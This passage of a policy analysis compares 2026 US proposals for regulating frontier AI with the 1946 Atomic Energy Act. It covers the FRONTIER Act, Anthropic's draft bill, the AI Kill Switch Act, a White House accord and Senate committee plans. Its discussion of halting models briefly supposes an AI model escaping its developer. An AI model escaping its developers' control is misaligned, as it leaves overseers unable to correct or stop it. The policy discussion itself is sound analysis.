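Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July they turned part of the draft into a bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would regulate private developers through the Commerce Department.

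The duties increase with a company's size. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also be assessed by a private verification organization. The government would license these organizations and could withdraw an organization's license if a model it had approved proved unsafe. The AEC's nearest equivalent was its panel of outside experts, but the AEC chose and paid those experts itself.

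The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Protection is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, so a model with greater expected benefits could be allowed a higher chance of disaster. Crowell & Moring reports that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

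The FRONTIER Act treats information in nearly the opposite way from the 1946 Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's output does not count as a catastrophic risk if the public could already find substantially the same information elsewhere. Floyd Abrams asked Congress for a similar exemption from the born-secret rule in 1980, but Congress did not grant it.

The bill requires the official in charge to keep the compute threshold at a level that captures dangerous models, taking account of more efficient training. More efficient training would call for lowering the threshold, but the bill lets her only raise it.

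*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for displacing safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. The essay also objects that the bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections, without which an employee could be fired for reporting a danger to the government.

Anthropic's own draft bill would let the government stop a model in fewer circumstances. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would cover developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours.

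The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend one. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer, not from a nuclear weapon. Supporters can argue that a judge would protect a company from a political order. Anthropic has reason to want that protection, since the Commerce Department stopped two of its models in June without going to court. The objection is that a judge would need time, and there might be none if a model had escaped. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in the draft, because it would be one of the companies covered.

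The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX), would instead rely on orders from the executive branch. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, and the Homeland Security Department could order them to use it (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Fines could reach $20 million a day (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*). The nearest equivalent in the 1946 Act was the AEC's power to recall fissile material from a careless user.

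The White House prefers voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company would have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord commits the companies sooner than any bill could, and its auditors might find faults, but a company that broke its promise would risk only embarrassment.

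### How much of the 1946 Act each proposal borrows

The table compares these proposals with seven instruments of the 1946 Act. "Part" marks a weaker or temporary version, and a dash marks an instrument that is not among a proposal's main provisions.

| Proposal | State title | Ban on private production | Secrecy by default | Patent limits | Staff vetting | Civilian commission | Dedicated committee |
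|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China commission's program | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Part | – | Part | – | – | – | – |
| ATOMIC Act | – | – | Part | – | – | – | – |
| Khanna's agency and planned bill | – | Part | – | – | – | Part | – |
| Sanders–Casar bill | – | Part | – | – | – | Part | – |
| Jayapal's charter | – | Part | – | – | – | Part | – |
| Ackerman's seizure | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
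| Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's draft bill | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| White House accord | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Senators' select committee | – | – | – | – | – | – | Part |

No proposal adopts more than two of the Act's seven instruments, even in part. Only Ackerman's fully matches any of them, and it leaves out the compensation that accompanied state ownership in 1946. A seizure would also need a ban on new private developers, as in the 1946 Act, because otherwise the staff of a seized company could resign and start another one.

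The Hawley–Blumenthal bill comes closer to state control than its single mention of nationalization suggests. Ownership mattered for plutonium because only one party could hold a given piece of it, but a government that obtained a model's weights for testing would have a working copy it could run without owning the company. The bill does not authorize officials to use the weights this way, but it does not forbid it either. The government's copy would also be one more that could be stolen.

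None of the proposals would limit patents, which is sensible because AI companies depend more on secrecy than on patents. None would require staff vetting either, which is more surprising given how much senators have worried about Chinese spies. Khanna's planned bill would punish employees for what they did, whereas section 10 of the 1946 Act required screening beforehand.

Most of the bills draw on how the government has regulated private reactors since 1954, with tests, permits, outside experts and shutdown orders, rather than on the 1946 monopoly. That approach suits a privately owned industry better, though the new regulators would start without the control of fuel and the expertise that gave the AEC its authority.

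### A committee for AI

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy received every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy, whereas AI bills go to whichever committees claim jurisdiction. Several senators want to change that. Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, reports that Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico asked for a select committee on September 24, two weeks after Ruben Gallego of Arizona had done the same. Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". His committee would hold hearings and develop recommendations but "complement, not displace" existing committees.

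Such a body would have less power than the Joint Committee had. It looks more like the special committee that Brien McMahon chaired in late 1945, whose members learned the physics and then wrote a law. That committee could report its own bill to the Senate, but Luján's letter left unclear whether his committee could do the same.

Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado made a similar proposal in November, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland preferred a joint committee of both chambers, and the Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for one because of the danger of AI that automates AI research. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking the subject away from committees like his "makes no sense". He has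 an interest in keeping it, but he has a point, since existing committees know the industries that use AI. An AI committee might face the same criticism as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which became so close to the AEC that other members of Congress struggled to check either.

The idea lost ground on December 1, when Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schumer has not taken a position, and that incoming House committee chairs are lobbying against a select panel in their chamber.

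House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of finding them, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The request resembles the AEC's duty to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", except that the companies can decline.

### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their congressional vote, though many of them may have been thinking of electricity bills.

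Even if every Democrat agreed, the bills would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so it would require eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. McMahon had an easier task in 1946 because Truman backed his bill. Trump remained opposed to regulation in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), although he had earlier favored kill switches.

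In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a podcast for people worried about AI risk, Wiblin thinks AI rules could probably get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto would be hard without weakening them. He cites polls in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, want safety rules even if they slow development. He expects narrower measures, such as forcing companies to protect their model weights from Chinese spies, to do better. He also suggests attaching AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass. A president finds it harder to veto a whole defense budget over one section, but the sponsors may have to trim that section to keep it in the bill.

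In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a veto because he thinks it could push Congress away from "heavy-handed" rules and towards light ones that address the main worries without holding back innovation. This would favor something like the FRONTIER Act over Khanna's or Jayapal's plans, but the FRONTIER Act is itself in doubt. Lau and colleagues relay a *Politico* report that Trahan is rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws and may go ahead without Obernolte. The change would please Democrats but could cost her the Republican votes she needs in the Senate.

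Democrats disagree about licensing, charters and liability, so the new majority has no agreed bill. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026), another law firm's analysis, predicts that Congress will have more influence through hearings, subpoenas and spending. Congress could, for example, fund model testing at the national laboratories without passing the ATOMIC Act, though Trump would still have to sign the spending bill.

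State ownership of AI has no apparent chance of passing this Congress. Events could change that, as they did in 1946, when news of a spy ring in Canada turned McMahon's fairly open bill into a much more secretive one within weeks. In September 2026, one researcher's resignation and warning prompted a flurry of proposals on Capitol Hill, most of them for regulation.
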